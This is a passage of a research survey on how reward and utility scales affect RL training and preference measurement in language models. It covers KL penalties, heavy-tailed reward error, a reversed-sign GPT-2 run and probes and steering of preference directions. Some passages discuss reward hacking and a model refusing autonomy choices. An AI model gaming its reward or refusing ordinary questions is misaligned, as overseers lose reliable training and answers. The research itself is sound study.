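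The algorithms therefore weight progress differently. REINFORCE treats raising p from 10% to 20% on one question as equal to raising it from 50% to 60% on another. The logarithm makes the first gain worth 3.8 times as much as the second, and the arcsine makes it worth 1.4 times as much. *DecompRL* (2026) describes such functions as ways of dividing an optimization budget among problems. If a model could learn to answer every question perfectly, maximizing any of these functions would lead to the same result. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any other function to p itself, while *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for the logarithm by analogy with ordinary supervised training.

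Evidence on learned reward models doesn't favour a single scale either. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a small Gemma model with PPO, a standard algorithm, and had another language model compare the trained model's responses with the original's.

| Reward used in training | Win rate against the original model, adjusted for length |
|---|---|
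| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score standardised by its running mean and spread | 0.03% |
| Score rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 67.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Sigmoid of the score minus a reference score | 70.8% |

At any moment, standardising the score and rescaling it to between 0 and 1 are both positive affine changes, yet one was disastrous and the other worked well. The log-sigmoid did much better than the raw score but, unlike in Wang and colleagues' experiments, left the model slightly worse than before.

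Fu and colleagues conclude that rewards should be bounded, rising quickly at first and then levelling off. They think much of the benefit comes from the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict future rewards and that performs poorly when rewards are very large. The sigmoid helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. To the extent that the benefit comes from the critic, the scale works because it suits the training algorithm, and its success is little evidence of what people value.

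Even someone who knows a user's true utility may do better by training on different values. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model offers a politically slanted response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the slanted response at 1 and the neutral one at 2. Training on those values with penalty weight β = 1 gives an expected utility of 1.23, but training on 0 and 3 gives 1.69. With only two responses, this change is equivalent to dividing β by three, so the example shows only that the penalty was too strong for this user.

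By their theorem, if the reward must lie between 0 and some limit B, the reward that maximises expected utility gives B to every response whose utility is above the resulting expected utility, and 0 to every response below it. With B = 1, the best reward for someone who values depth gives 1 to a full tank and 0 to the other two depths. The expected depth is then 7.03 metres, compared with 6.88 when we reward depth itself. This reward doesn't preserve the full ranking, since it treats 6 metres and an empty tank alike. Its advantage depends on limiting the size of the reward instead of the KL divergence. Rewarding depth with a lower β would give about 7.30 metres for the same divergence.

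### Why heavy tails depend on the scale

A KL penalty protects against errors in the reward only if extremely high scores are rare enough. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the original model's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target score and any positive limit on KL divergence, some model has an average score above the target and a KL divergence below the limit.

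For example, suppose the chance that the original model's response scores above t is 1/t³ for every t of at least 1. The average score is 1.5, and one response in a billion scores above 1,000. Now suppose a trained model gives a response scoring above 1,000 once in every thousand attempts and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score doubles to 3, but its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.013.

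If we replace each score by its logarithm, the ranking, the trained model and the KL divergence stay the same, but the average logarithm rises by only about 2%, from 0.333 to 0.340. The logarithms have an exponential distribution, which is not heavy-tailed, so a small divergence can produce only a small gain. The ranking therefore doesn't determine whether a reward has a heavy tail, and we can't learn whether a KL penalty will work from a method that recovers the reward only up to an increasing transformation.

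The danger comes from errors in the reward, which Kwa and colleagues write as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. If X is heavy-tailed and V is not, some models get an enormous reward with almost no KL divergence from the original model, but their true utility is no better than the original's. If X and V are both light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true utility without limit.

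Taking the logarithm of a heavy-tailed reward makes the penalty effective again, but it doesn't make the highest-scoring responses better. Kwa and colleagues also consider keeping only the responses whose reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of the true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the threshold rises, the average true utility of the remaining responses falls back to that of the original model. No increasing transformation of U can help, because this selection depends only on how the responses are ranked.

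Compressing the scale can also do harm when the true reward has a heavy tail. A stock-trading program should account for rare, enormous gains and losses, but it would have little incentive to do so if we capped its reward.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models. The scores looked light-tailed on most of the text they tried, which suggests the errors are light-tailed too. But they doubt the errors are independent of true utility, and conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

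## What settles whether more or less of the variable is pursued

To tell whether the pump operator wants a full tank or an empty one, we need to know whether the recovered number w goes up or down as the water rises, and whether the operator's choices raise or lower w. If w goes up with the water and the operator raises w, the operator wants a full tank. If only one of these is reversed, the operator wants an empty tank, but if both are reversed, the operator still wants a full one.

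The two questions need different evidence. If we know that one photographed tank is fuller than another, we can compare their values of w to see whether w rises or falls with depth. If depth varies continuously, one such comparison settles the direction for all depths, but we learn nothing about the operator. If we see the operator choose between two guaranteed depths and know w for each, we learn whether the operator raises w, but not whether that means more water or less. This assumes the operator didn't choose by mistake, a proviso that comes from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. An engineer who wants another machine to make the same choices between guaranteed depths only needs to know that the operator raises w. To say whether the operator wants more water or less, we also need to know whether w rises or falls with depth.

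### What a wrong sign does

An assistant that mistakes depth for volume makes mistakes only in choices that involve risks or trade-offs. If the sign is reversed instead, the assistant treats the worst outcome as the best, so it drains the tank and chooses the worse of two lotteries whenever one dominates the other.

The sign matters more when a system selects harder. When the controller that proposes depths of 0, 6 or 10 metres at random keeps the higher-scoring of two proposals, the average depth is 7.56 metres if the sign is right and 3.11 metres if it is wrong. With four proposals, the averages are 9.14 and 1.23 metres. An error in scale would not change any of these figures. Similarly, if the sign is reversed in training with a KL penalty, better responses lose probability relative to worse ones, and the average true reward falls below where it started.

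Researchers at OpenAI once accidentally reversed a reward while training GPT-2, a language model, to write text that people rated highly. The model had 774 million parameters, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that a change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so training pushed the model towards low ratings while keeping it close to natural language. The instructions told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote only that, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

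A more accurate reward model wouldn't have helped the 2019 run, because it would have picked out the worst text more reliably. Errors in scale can also ruin a training run. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on raw scores almost never beat the original. Training failed in that case, whereas the 2019 run did well at the opposite of its intended task. A reversed sign is easy to spot once someone looks, and the 2019 researchers suggest letting any rater halt the training, as Toyota's workers can stop a production line. An error in scale may go unnoticed until the system faces a choice that depends on it.

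### Finding truth without knowing which end is true

Some researchers look for a direction inside a language model, meaning a combination of its activations (the numbers it computes as it reads), that separates true statements from false ones. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which looks for such a direction without needing examples marked true or false.

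The method takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?", adds the answer "Yes" and then the answer "No", and records the activations for each version. It subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each of them, and does the same for "No", to stop the two words themselves from giving the answer away. It then trains a probe, a small classifier that turns activations into a number p between 0 and 1, to minimise the average of

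[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}².

The first term is smallest when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 every time.

Replacing p with 1 − p throughout leaves the first term unchanged, and the second too if the two numbers add up to 1. (If they don't quite, the version with the smaller total scores slightly better, regardless of truth.) A probe that finds the true answers and one that finds the false answers therefore do equally well. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the formula doesn't determine which is which. In their tests they scored each probe under both labelings and kept the higher accuracy. The average of 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for a calibrated version of asking the models directly, measures how well the probes separated the two sides when someone else says which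 side is which.

They also describe a way to find out which side is true without labels, at least in principle. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement. The side the probe puts that statement on is the false side. Negation can't settle this because it only swaps true and false. "And" can, because one false part makes the whole statement false, while one true part isn't enough to make it true. The test works only if the model's activations also represent whether joined statements are true.

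Even a probe trained on labelled statements can point the wrong way on new ones. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on statements containing "not". In layers 4 to 10 of a 32-layer Llama model, the probes separated true from false negated statements almost perfectly, but gave the false ones higher scores. The chance that a random true statement scored higher than a random false one was close to 0, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

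One simple explanation is that the early layers represent whether the city and the country belong together, since a match makes a plain statement true but a negated one false. At layer 7, a direction whose link to truth reverses with "not" explained about 38% of the truth-related variance, while a general direction that tracks truth in both kinds of statement explained about 10%. Later in the network, the general direction became dominant, and probes trained on plain statements classified negated ones correctly. They also correctly classified statements joined by "and", which is encouraging for the test that Burns and colleagues proposed. But labelled examples show which way a direction points only for statements that the model processes as it processes the examples.

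### A preference direction that follows the persona

Truth probes concern a number's sign, but to find a number that a model's choices increase, researchers can train a probe on the choices themselves. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks and recorded which task each model chose to complete. They fitted utilities for 6,000 tasks to these choices, then trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the model's activations at the end of the prompt. On tasks held back from training, the correlation between predicted and fitted utility was about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. Because the utilities were fitted to the model's choices, a high probe reading goes with a task that the model tends to pick.

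Which tasks get high readings depends on the character the model is playing. Gilg and colleagues took 500 harmful requests and paired each with a harmless one on the same topic. They added a response that fulfilled each request and read the probe at the end of it. When Gemma played its default character, a helpful assistant, the harmful requests scored 4.52 lower than the harmless ones on average. When a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character who delights in cruelty, the harmful requests scored 1.15 higher.

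The evil prompt also changes the conversation's text, so a probe might detect the difference from wording alone. As a control, the researchers trained another probe to predict the same utilities from the output of a text encoder, a separate model that turns a passage into a list of numbers summarising its content.

| Average score of harmful minus harmless | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
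| Probe on Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Probe on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The gap shrank in the control but didn't change sign. The control could respond to instructions, since its scores for true and false statements reversed when the prompt demanded lies. A third persona, which wasn't evil, shrank the gap in Gemma's own readings without reversing it, so a persona prompt alone doesn't cause the reversal.

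Gilg and colleagues tested whether the direction affects choices. They *steered* the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations on the words of one task and subtracting the same amount on the words of the other. As the multiple rose from −0.06 to +0.06 times the activations' average size, the chance that Gemma chose the steered task rose from about 0.01 to about 0.99. Random directions of the same size had no effect. Across six other personas, the average chance rose from about 0.05 to about 0.95. Steering could also make the evil persona choose harmless tasks, which counts against the idea that the direction merely makes the model follow its persona prompt more closely.

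Under every persona, then, Gemma tends to choose tasks with higher readings, but the link between readings and harm reverses between personas. This suggests that the direction tracks whatever the active persona favours rather than fixed content. Results from open-ended conversations fit this account, since steering upwards made the evil persona more evil but left the default assistant's evilness rating at the bottom of the scale. The direction also affected when the model refused requests or raised ethical concerns, so its influence extends beyond choices between pairs of tasks. Someone who knew only that Gemma picks tasks with high readings would not know whether those tasks were harmful.

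The clear reversal on harm appeared only in Gemma, and only at the end of the supplied response. The gap narrowed without changing sign in Qwen, and at the end of the request in both models. In a small trial, steering barely changed Qwen's choices, although the probe predicted them better than it predicted Gemma's. When the researchers made Qwen sadistic by further training instead of a prompt, the default assistant's probe barely predicted its preferences (correlation −0.10). Steering along this direction is enough to change Gemma's choices, but 98–99% of them stayed the same when the researchers removed the direction from its activations, so Gemma can evidently choose without it.

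### When a model begins to act on a direction

A direction in a model's activations may have a well-defined good end before the model's choices depend on it. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) averaged each model's activations over short passages depicting good states, such as contentment and relief, and over passages depicting bad ones, such as distress and dread. They subtracted the bad average from the good one and, after some cleaning, obtained a direction from bad to good.

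In their strictest test, Berg and Kaiser had a model describe two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. They then ran the text through the model again, steering it along the direction only during the passages about one zone. They switched the steering off and asked which zone the model would continue in. The text was identical in every condition, so any effect had to come through the KV cache, where the model stores intermediate results from what it has already read. Positive steering made the model favour the steered zone, negative steering made it favour the other, and stronger steering had larger effects.

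The effect was robust in five of the seven models Berg and Kaiser tested. The exceptions were Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, the model whose choices Gilg and colleagues steered easily. When Berg and Kaiser also asked which zone the model would rather avoid, the effect reversed in every model that had shown it, so steering wasn't simply making one zone's name more likely to come up.

Pushing in only one direction can mislead. When Berg and Kaiser steered along unrelated directions, such as large versus small, some of them shifted the model's choice the same way whether the push was positive or negative. That suggests a general tendency to avoid a steered zone. If e(d) is the effect of a dose d, the part due to the direction is

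[e(d) − e(−d)]/2,

and the part due to steering of either sign is [e(d) + e(−d)]/2. Only the part due to the direction bears on whether the model pursues more or less.

In OLMo-2-32B, choice came to depend on the direction mainly during training on preference comparisons with DPO. The effect was nearly absent in the base model, which had learned only to predict text. Berg and Kaiser computed the good-versus-bad direction separately for versions of the model saved at different stages of training, and the directions were nearly identical. The base model therefore already had the direction, and preference training connected it to choice.

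The model may be pursuing a property of the zone here rather than a state of its own. Its choice moved about as much when the steered passages described visits by someone called Maya as when they described its own visits. Berg and Kaiser leave open whether the models experience anything.

### Avoiding the low end without seeking the high end

In another experiment, Berg and Kaiser gave OLMo-2-32B a tool that cleared an unexplained "adjustment" to its activations and a tool that applied one. The model cleared full-strength negative steering on about 35% of turns and half-strength negative steering on about 21%. It cleared positive steering on only 4–5% of turns and random steering on about 7%. But it didn't clearly seek positive steering. It applied full-strength positive steering in 13.5% of conversations, compared with 10% when it hadn't been steered, a difference that could easily be due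 to chance.

An operator who tops up any tank below 3 metres and is content with the rest would behave in much the same way. This operator prefers more water to less at the bottom of the range but has no preference at the top, so we would have to test both ends to see the pattern. An operator who wants exactly 6 metres adds water at 3 metres and drains it at 9. Over the whole range, this operator's goal variable is closeness to 6 metres, and whether they want more or less water depends on the current level.

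The tool experiment covered only one model. Steering also changed what the model wrote, so the model may have been reacting to its own gloomy text.

### A progress signal is not the same as a preference

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a direction in Qwen3-8B that has a good end and affects behaviour, but doesn't govern choices between options in the same way. They used conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule and gets +1 or −1 as feedback. They compared activations before and after the words that satisfied the rule, once the player had worked it out.

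Readings along this axis were higher when the model wrote that its answer to a mathematics problem was correct, and they dropped just before it changed its approach. Steering upwards made the model backtrack less and write code with fewer comments, while steering downwards did the opposite. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the axis tracks how confident the model is that its current approach will succeed.

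They also steered the model along the axis while it read one option in a list. The model chose that option about 38% of the time without steering, and less often when steered either way along the axis. They then tried a second direction, which contrasts a paragraph written after the first positive feedback with the one written just before it. Steering upwards along this direction raised the rate from 37.7% to 44.1%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the second direction represents how good something is, while the value axis represents how well the model's own work is going.

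Suppose we tamper with the tank's gauge so that it shows 9 metres when the depth is 5. An operator who wants a full tank may then slow the pump. If we assumed that an operator who wants more water would pump harder at a higher reading, we would wrongly conclude that this one wants less. If we instead raise the depth that the operator expects from one of two plans, the same operator becomes more likely to choose that plan. So to infer from an intervention whether someone wants more or less of a variable, we need to know whether the number we changed describes the present state or the expected result of an option.

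### Why steering does not measure the scale

If steering the variable up for an option makes a model choose that option more often, and steering it down makes the model choose it less often, the model's choices favour higher values of the variable, at least under the conditions of the test. This conclusion holds under any increasing change of scale. But even a complete record of how often the model chooses the option at each steering strength does not determine the scale.

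The frequencies depend both on the option's advantage in value over its rival and on the function that turns this advantage into a probability of choice. As with the photographs of the tank, a change in one can offset a change of scale in the other. Under the Bradley–Terry curve, probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99 correspond to advantages of about −4.6 and +4.6, but a different curve would give different spacings. The size of the push doesn't supply a scale either, because its units don't measure how much a model values anything. Gilg and colleagues state it as a fraction of the activations' average size, while Berg and Kaiser base theirs on the strongest dose at which each model still writes coherently.

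Gilg and colleagues found that when both tasks were harmless and they steered only one, steering Gemma away from that task could stop it from choosing the task at all, but steering toward it helped only a little. They suggest that the default assistant already values most harmless tasks highly, which leaves little room to raise those values. In support of this, steering toward a task worked better under the evil persona, raising the chance of choosing it above 70%. But the choice frequencies alone are consistent with a limit either in the values themselves or in the mechanism that turns values into choices.

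Pushes could still measure differences in value if they added up. Suppose a model is indifferent between an empty tank and a depth of 6 metres when the empty tank gets a push of 2 units, and between depths of 6 and 10 metres when the 6-metre option gets a push of 1 unit. If each unit adds the same value everywhere, going from 0 to 6 metres is worth twice as much as going from 6 to 10. We could check whether an empty tank needs 3 units to match 10 metres. Any other amount would mean that the pushes don't form a consistent scale. Even if it does need 3, we would still have to find out whether the same scale predicts the model's choices between lotteries or its trade-offs between one day's water and another's.

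## Whether language models' utilities have a meaningful scale

Steering doesn't determine the scale of a model's goal, so researchers have tried to infer it from the model's choices. They fit a utility to each outcome and compare the differences between utilities, which makes sense only if those differences reflect something about the model and not just the fitting method.

### Where the scale of a fitted utility comes from

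Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They repeated each question, swapped the order of the options, and fitted a Thurstonian model to the answers. This model assumes that the utility of each outcome fluctuates around a mean μ, following a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with spread σ. The chance of choosing x over y is then

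Φ((μ(x) − μ(y))/√(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t.

In a Thurstonian model, as in Bradley–Terry, the scale comes from the assumed shape of the noise. The operator from earlier picks 6 metres over an empty tank 73% of the time and 10 metres over 6 metres 88% of the time. If every σ is 1, the Thurstonian utility gaps are 0.87 and 1.66, so the step from 6 to 10 metres is worth 1.9 times the step from empty to 6, compared with 2 times under Bradley–Terry. The two models disagree more about lopsided choices. If the operator picked 10 metres over 6 metres 99.9% of the time, the ratio, which a ranking alone could not determine, would be 5.0 with the Thurstonian model's Gaussian noise and 6.9 under Bradley–Terry.

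The unit is a convention, because doubling every μ and every σ changes no probability. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) sets every σ to 1. Gilg and colleagues note that each of their fits is determined only up to an affine change, and they standardise the utilities before comparing personas. Mazeika and colleagues let σ differ between outcomes, which takes more data to estimate. With three outcomes there are three choice frequencies but four unknowns, even after we fix the zero and the unit. With five outcomes there are ten frequencies and eight unknowns, so the model can fail to fit the data.

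Some of the noise comes from temperature, a setting that the user controls. A language model gives each possible next word a score, called a logit, and then picks a word at random, favouring high scores. Temperature determines how strongly it favours them. Buchanan and Foster (2026) show in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that when a model answers "A" or "B" in a single word, this procedure is mathematically the same as a standard economic model of noisy choice. The noise in answers to a fixed prompt therefore follows the Bradley–Terry curve, not the Gaussian one. Suppose the logit gaps for two pairs are 1 and 2. A Gaussian fit makes the second gap 1.9 times the first at a temperature of 1, but 1.6 times at 0.25. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always picks the answer with the higher score, so its answers show only the ranking.

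The order of the options can distort the scale as well. Mazeika and colleagues found that models sometimes pick "A" (or "B") whichever outcome it stands for. They think this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose, so they average the two orders, which turns such answers into a 50–50 split. The fitted utilities then predict new choices much better. But averaging can shrink real gaps in utility. Suppose a model would pick x over y 88% of the time, and a bias toward the label A adds 4 to the log odds of whichever outcome has it. The model then picks x 99.8% of the time when x is A and 12% when x is B, which averages 56%. The ranking is still right, but the Gaussian fit makes the gap about an eighth of its proper size. Buchanan and Foster combine the log odds from the two orders instead of the probabilities, so this bias cancels.

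### Testing the scale with lotteries

Mazeika and colleagues also tested the scale with evidence independent of the noise. They fitted utilities to lotteries in the same way as to other outcomes, then compared each lottery's utility with the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. The probabilities were explicit in some lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, and implicit in others. For example, a Democratic victory in the 2028 US presidential election is in effect a lottery over the possible candidates.

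For both kinds of lottery, the average error was smaller in more capable models, as measured by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For implied lotteries, the correlation between MMLU score and error was −0.68. The open models ranged from half a billion to 405 billion parameters.

This is an independent check because a wrong scale would usually fail it. Suppose a model maximises expected depth, but the noise leads us to a scale g(z) instead of z. The fit then gives an even chance of 0 or 10 metres a utility of g(5), the same as a certain 5 metres, while the average utility of the two outcomes is (g(0) + g(10))/2. These agree for every lottery only if g is a straight line, as in the proof for expected utility.

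However, a scale with a small average error can still be bent enough to change a choice. If g(z) is z to the power 1.2, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the two figures are 0.44 and 0.5, which looks like a good match. Yet this bend makes the pump operator take the 55% chance of a full tank instead of a certain 6 metres. Implied lotteries are also a weaker test of the scale, because the result depends on the model's beliefs. If a lottery has two possible outcomes, its expected utility can match any value between their utilities, given the right probability.

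A failed test doesn't prove that the scale is wrong either. Ada, the cautious operator who values every metre equally, would fail even if the noise in her choices reflected exactly how much she values water. Her caution would put the even gamble a quarter of the way up that scale instead of halfway. Passing the test shows that the scale from noisy choices agrees with the scale from gambles. The correlation with MMLU suggests that the two agree better in more capable models, but it doesn't show that they agree closely enough to settle difficult choices.

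The best-known finding in *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o appeared willing to trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, depends less on the scale than it seems to. Mazeika and colleagues got such exchange rates by asking what quantity of one good has the same utility as a given quantity of another, which depends only on how the model ranks them. The scale matters only because they fitted a logarithmic curve to each good to estimate the utilities of quantities they hadn't asked about. Their claim that the utilities of different models converge does use the distances between utilities, since it compares whole lists of them.

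### Whether models obey the axioms

If a model breaks the axioms of expected utility, no utility scale fits all its choices among lotteries. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested several families of models on completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Models satisfied these axioms more often when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. Without it, they often failed even basic requirements. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B valued money almost linearly and barely distorted the stated probabilities. It switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble when the gamble's expected value rose above the sure amount.

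That scale was easy to change. When a prompt told it to feel fear, the model almost never gambled, and its fitted utility of money became concave. Adding a fear direction to the model's activations had a similar but smaller effect. Emotional prompts and steering both reduced compliance with the axioms only slightly, so they mostly changed the model's preferences.

Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investment portfolios in a single word, without reasoning. The portfolios' expected returns ranged from 2% to 18%, and their standard deviations from 10% to 55%. Every model preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. Preferences were transitive in at least 95% of tests for every model except Claude 4.5 Haiku, whose preferences were transitive in 86%.

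The models did much worse when the researchers added a third portfolio that was clearly inferior to the other two. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives (a different condition from the independence axiom for lotteries), this shouldn't change the odds between the original pair. On an index where 1 means no change, scores ran from 0.12 for Gemma 4, a 15-fold change in the odds, to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B, a change of about 17%. But Gemma's log odds respond about 38 times as strongly as Llama's to a difference in return. Adding the third portfolio therefore shifts the odds as much as a difference in return of very roughly 1.8 percentage points would for Gemma and 4.1 for Llama, so the model with the best score isn't clearly the steadiest. Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ordering of portfolios is fairly stable but the intensity of its preferences is not. This is a serious problem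 for any method that infers utility gaps from choice frequencies.

They also estimated each model's attitude to risk by assuming that it values a portfolio at

μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is now the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent. All twelve models were risk-averse, with β from 0.003 to 0.011. At the low end, a model prefers a 10% return with a standard deviation of 30% to a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10%, and at the high end it prefers the safer portfolio. Since β is a ratio of two slopes, it doesn't depend on the unit of the logits. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a β of 0.0045, their method recovered 0.00456 from portfolios it hadn't seen in training, which shows that the method can find a scale when there is one.

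The quadratic formula is an assumption, and other formulas may fit better. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, fitted many families of utility function to six models' choices between lotteries. The best family varied from model to model, although all six models had scored as average risk-takers on a standard questionnaire. The best family for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct predicted 94% of its new choices, but the best for a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 predicted only 60%, where guessing would get about half. Llama's best family values a lottery as a whole and doesn't give each outcome its own utility, so even a 94% fit didn't yield the kind of scale that von Neumann and Morgenstern described.

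Other experiments support the expected-utility description. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that models' choices were generally consistent with expected utility and largely stable across prompts and temperatures. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models decided whether to accept contracts at which they might fail, and the utility of wealth inferred from their decisions was increasing and risk-averse for every model. But a model can satisfy all the expected-utility axioms and still have a terrible utility function, as *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes.

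### Models that treat the stated number as the utility

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, measured the sure amount that a model values the same as an even gamble. In one test, the gamble paid 20 tokens or nothing, and the sure amount ranged from 5 to 15 tokens. Among OpenAI's full-size models, the average point at which the model switched from the gamble to the sure amount rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6's result is effectively risk-neutral, since a model that gambles against a sure 9 tokens but takes a sure 10, the gamble's expected value, gets a figure of 9.5.

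Most of the newest models also switched abruptly, always gambling at one sure amount and never at the next. A Thurstonian fit estimates the distances between utilities from inconsistent choices, so these choices provide little information about them, as with a judge who never makes mistakes. The lotteries still give a scale, but it is the number of tokens written in the prompt. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are steadier because they compute the expected value and act on it. Older models usually computed it too, but the details of the situation more often outweighed it.

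A model that does this may have a different scale for each way of describing the same outcomes. For example, it would refuse the pump operator's gamble if the prompt gives depths and take it if the prompt gives volumes. It would satisfy the axioms within each description, so a lottery test that used only one of them would confirm the scale. Offering the same gambles in both units would show whether the model's scale changes with the description.

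Mikaelson and colleagues warn that they haven't separated attitude to risk from the value of further units of a good. They argue that maximising the expected amount is strong evidence of risk neutrality if there is no reason to think each further unit is worth more than the last. The argument is reasonable for a currency that the experimenter invented, but less so for public transport or medical treatment, where further units may matter less once people have enough.

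### Whether one utility function fits across tasks

Some apparent inconsistencies fit a single utility function. Mikaelson and colleagues offered gambles with equal chances of paying half or one and a half times an expected amount of money. Claude Opus 5 gave up about 5% of the expected value to avoid the risk when that amount was $10, and about 15% when it was $10 million. An agent with logarithmic utility would give up 13.4% at every amount, so fitting Opus's choices requires a curve that bends less than the logarithm for small sums and more for large ones, which the axioms allow.

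Who receives the tokens also matters to some models. These are the sure amounts at which they switched.

| Model | Tokens for itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |

We can count ten tokens for a person and ten tokens for the model as different outcomes, each with its own utility. That keeps expected utility theory intact, but a scale measured for one recipient then doesn't carry over to another.

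Shifts caused by presentation are harder to excuse. Opus 5's switching point moved by 1.46 tokens depending on whether it saw all the sure amounts together or one at a time, and by 0.95 tokens depending on which option came first. The switching points of the other three frontier models in this test barely moved. Opus 5.5 refused so many questions that the analysis excluded it. The model refused to choose between two levels of autonomy for itself on 89% of calls when the gamble came first, and on 1% when the sure option came first.

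Mazeika and colleagues also found high correlations between GPT-4o's utilities in seven languages, under different wordings, and after long passages of computer code. But a high correlation is weak evidence that the scale stayed the same. If depths are spread evenly from 0 to 10 metres, the correlation between depth and depth cubed is 0.92, even though using them as utilities leads to different choices under risk. Asking a model to adopt a persona changes even the broad pattern of its utilities. Gilg and colleagues fitted separate utilities to seven personas of one model, and no two sets had a correlation above 0.51 in absolute value.

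The hardest test of a scale is whether it predicts behaviour in a different kind of task. In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) gave 54 models risk surveys, lotteries and dilemmas that people had written about their own lives, such as whether to retrain for a new career. They kept the 29 models that were capable and consistent enough to score. Models that described themselves as more willing to take risks gave riskier advice, but their choices among lotteries didn't predict their advice. Among 254 human participants, lottery scores didn't predict which kind of advice they preferred, either.

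For lotteries with a top prize of $10, many models maximised expected value, as if answering a mathematics question. Clear differences between models appeared only with prizes of $1,000 or more, and those differences didn't predict how risky the models' written advice was. Surveys did predict this under three versions of the prompts, and the link grew stronger with more reasoning, but it was no longer reliable at the lowest reasoning setting. A measurement from lotteries is therefore a poor guide to what a model will recommend. Because these results compare models with one another, however, each model could still have a utility function that covers both lotteries and advice.

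*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) asks whether fitted utilities affect how hard a model works. Each of its 28 sets of utilities predicted more than 85% of new choices between outcomes. The models then did tasks framed as competitions, in which a sponsor would fund a given outcome if the model's work won. Judges compared work for an outcome the model ranked high with work for one it ranked low. The paper reports a gap between utilities and behaviour. A model may therefore use a consistent ranking of outcomes to answer questions about preferences but not to decide how hard to work. Mazeika and colleagues had found a closer link between utilities and behaviour in another setting, where the largest models named their highest-utility option in over 60% of open-ended questions.

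Even a single ranking may be too simple to describe a model's preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues for several rankings. If so, a better noise model for one scale wouldn't solve the problem. So far, a single utility function can describe a model well within one kind of task and one way of asking, but the evidence doesn't support applying the sizes of the differences between its utilities to other tasks or other ways of asking without a new test.

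### A variable with a natural unit

Some variables inside a model have a unit. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether its answer to a problem would be correct, with 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. They found that the probe worked about as well when it read fewer than 1% of a layer's neurons, which they call *value neurons*. If later rewards are not discounted, the probe should learn the probability of success. Unlike a utility, a probability has a fixed zero and a fixed unit, so even an affine change would make it wrong.

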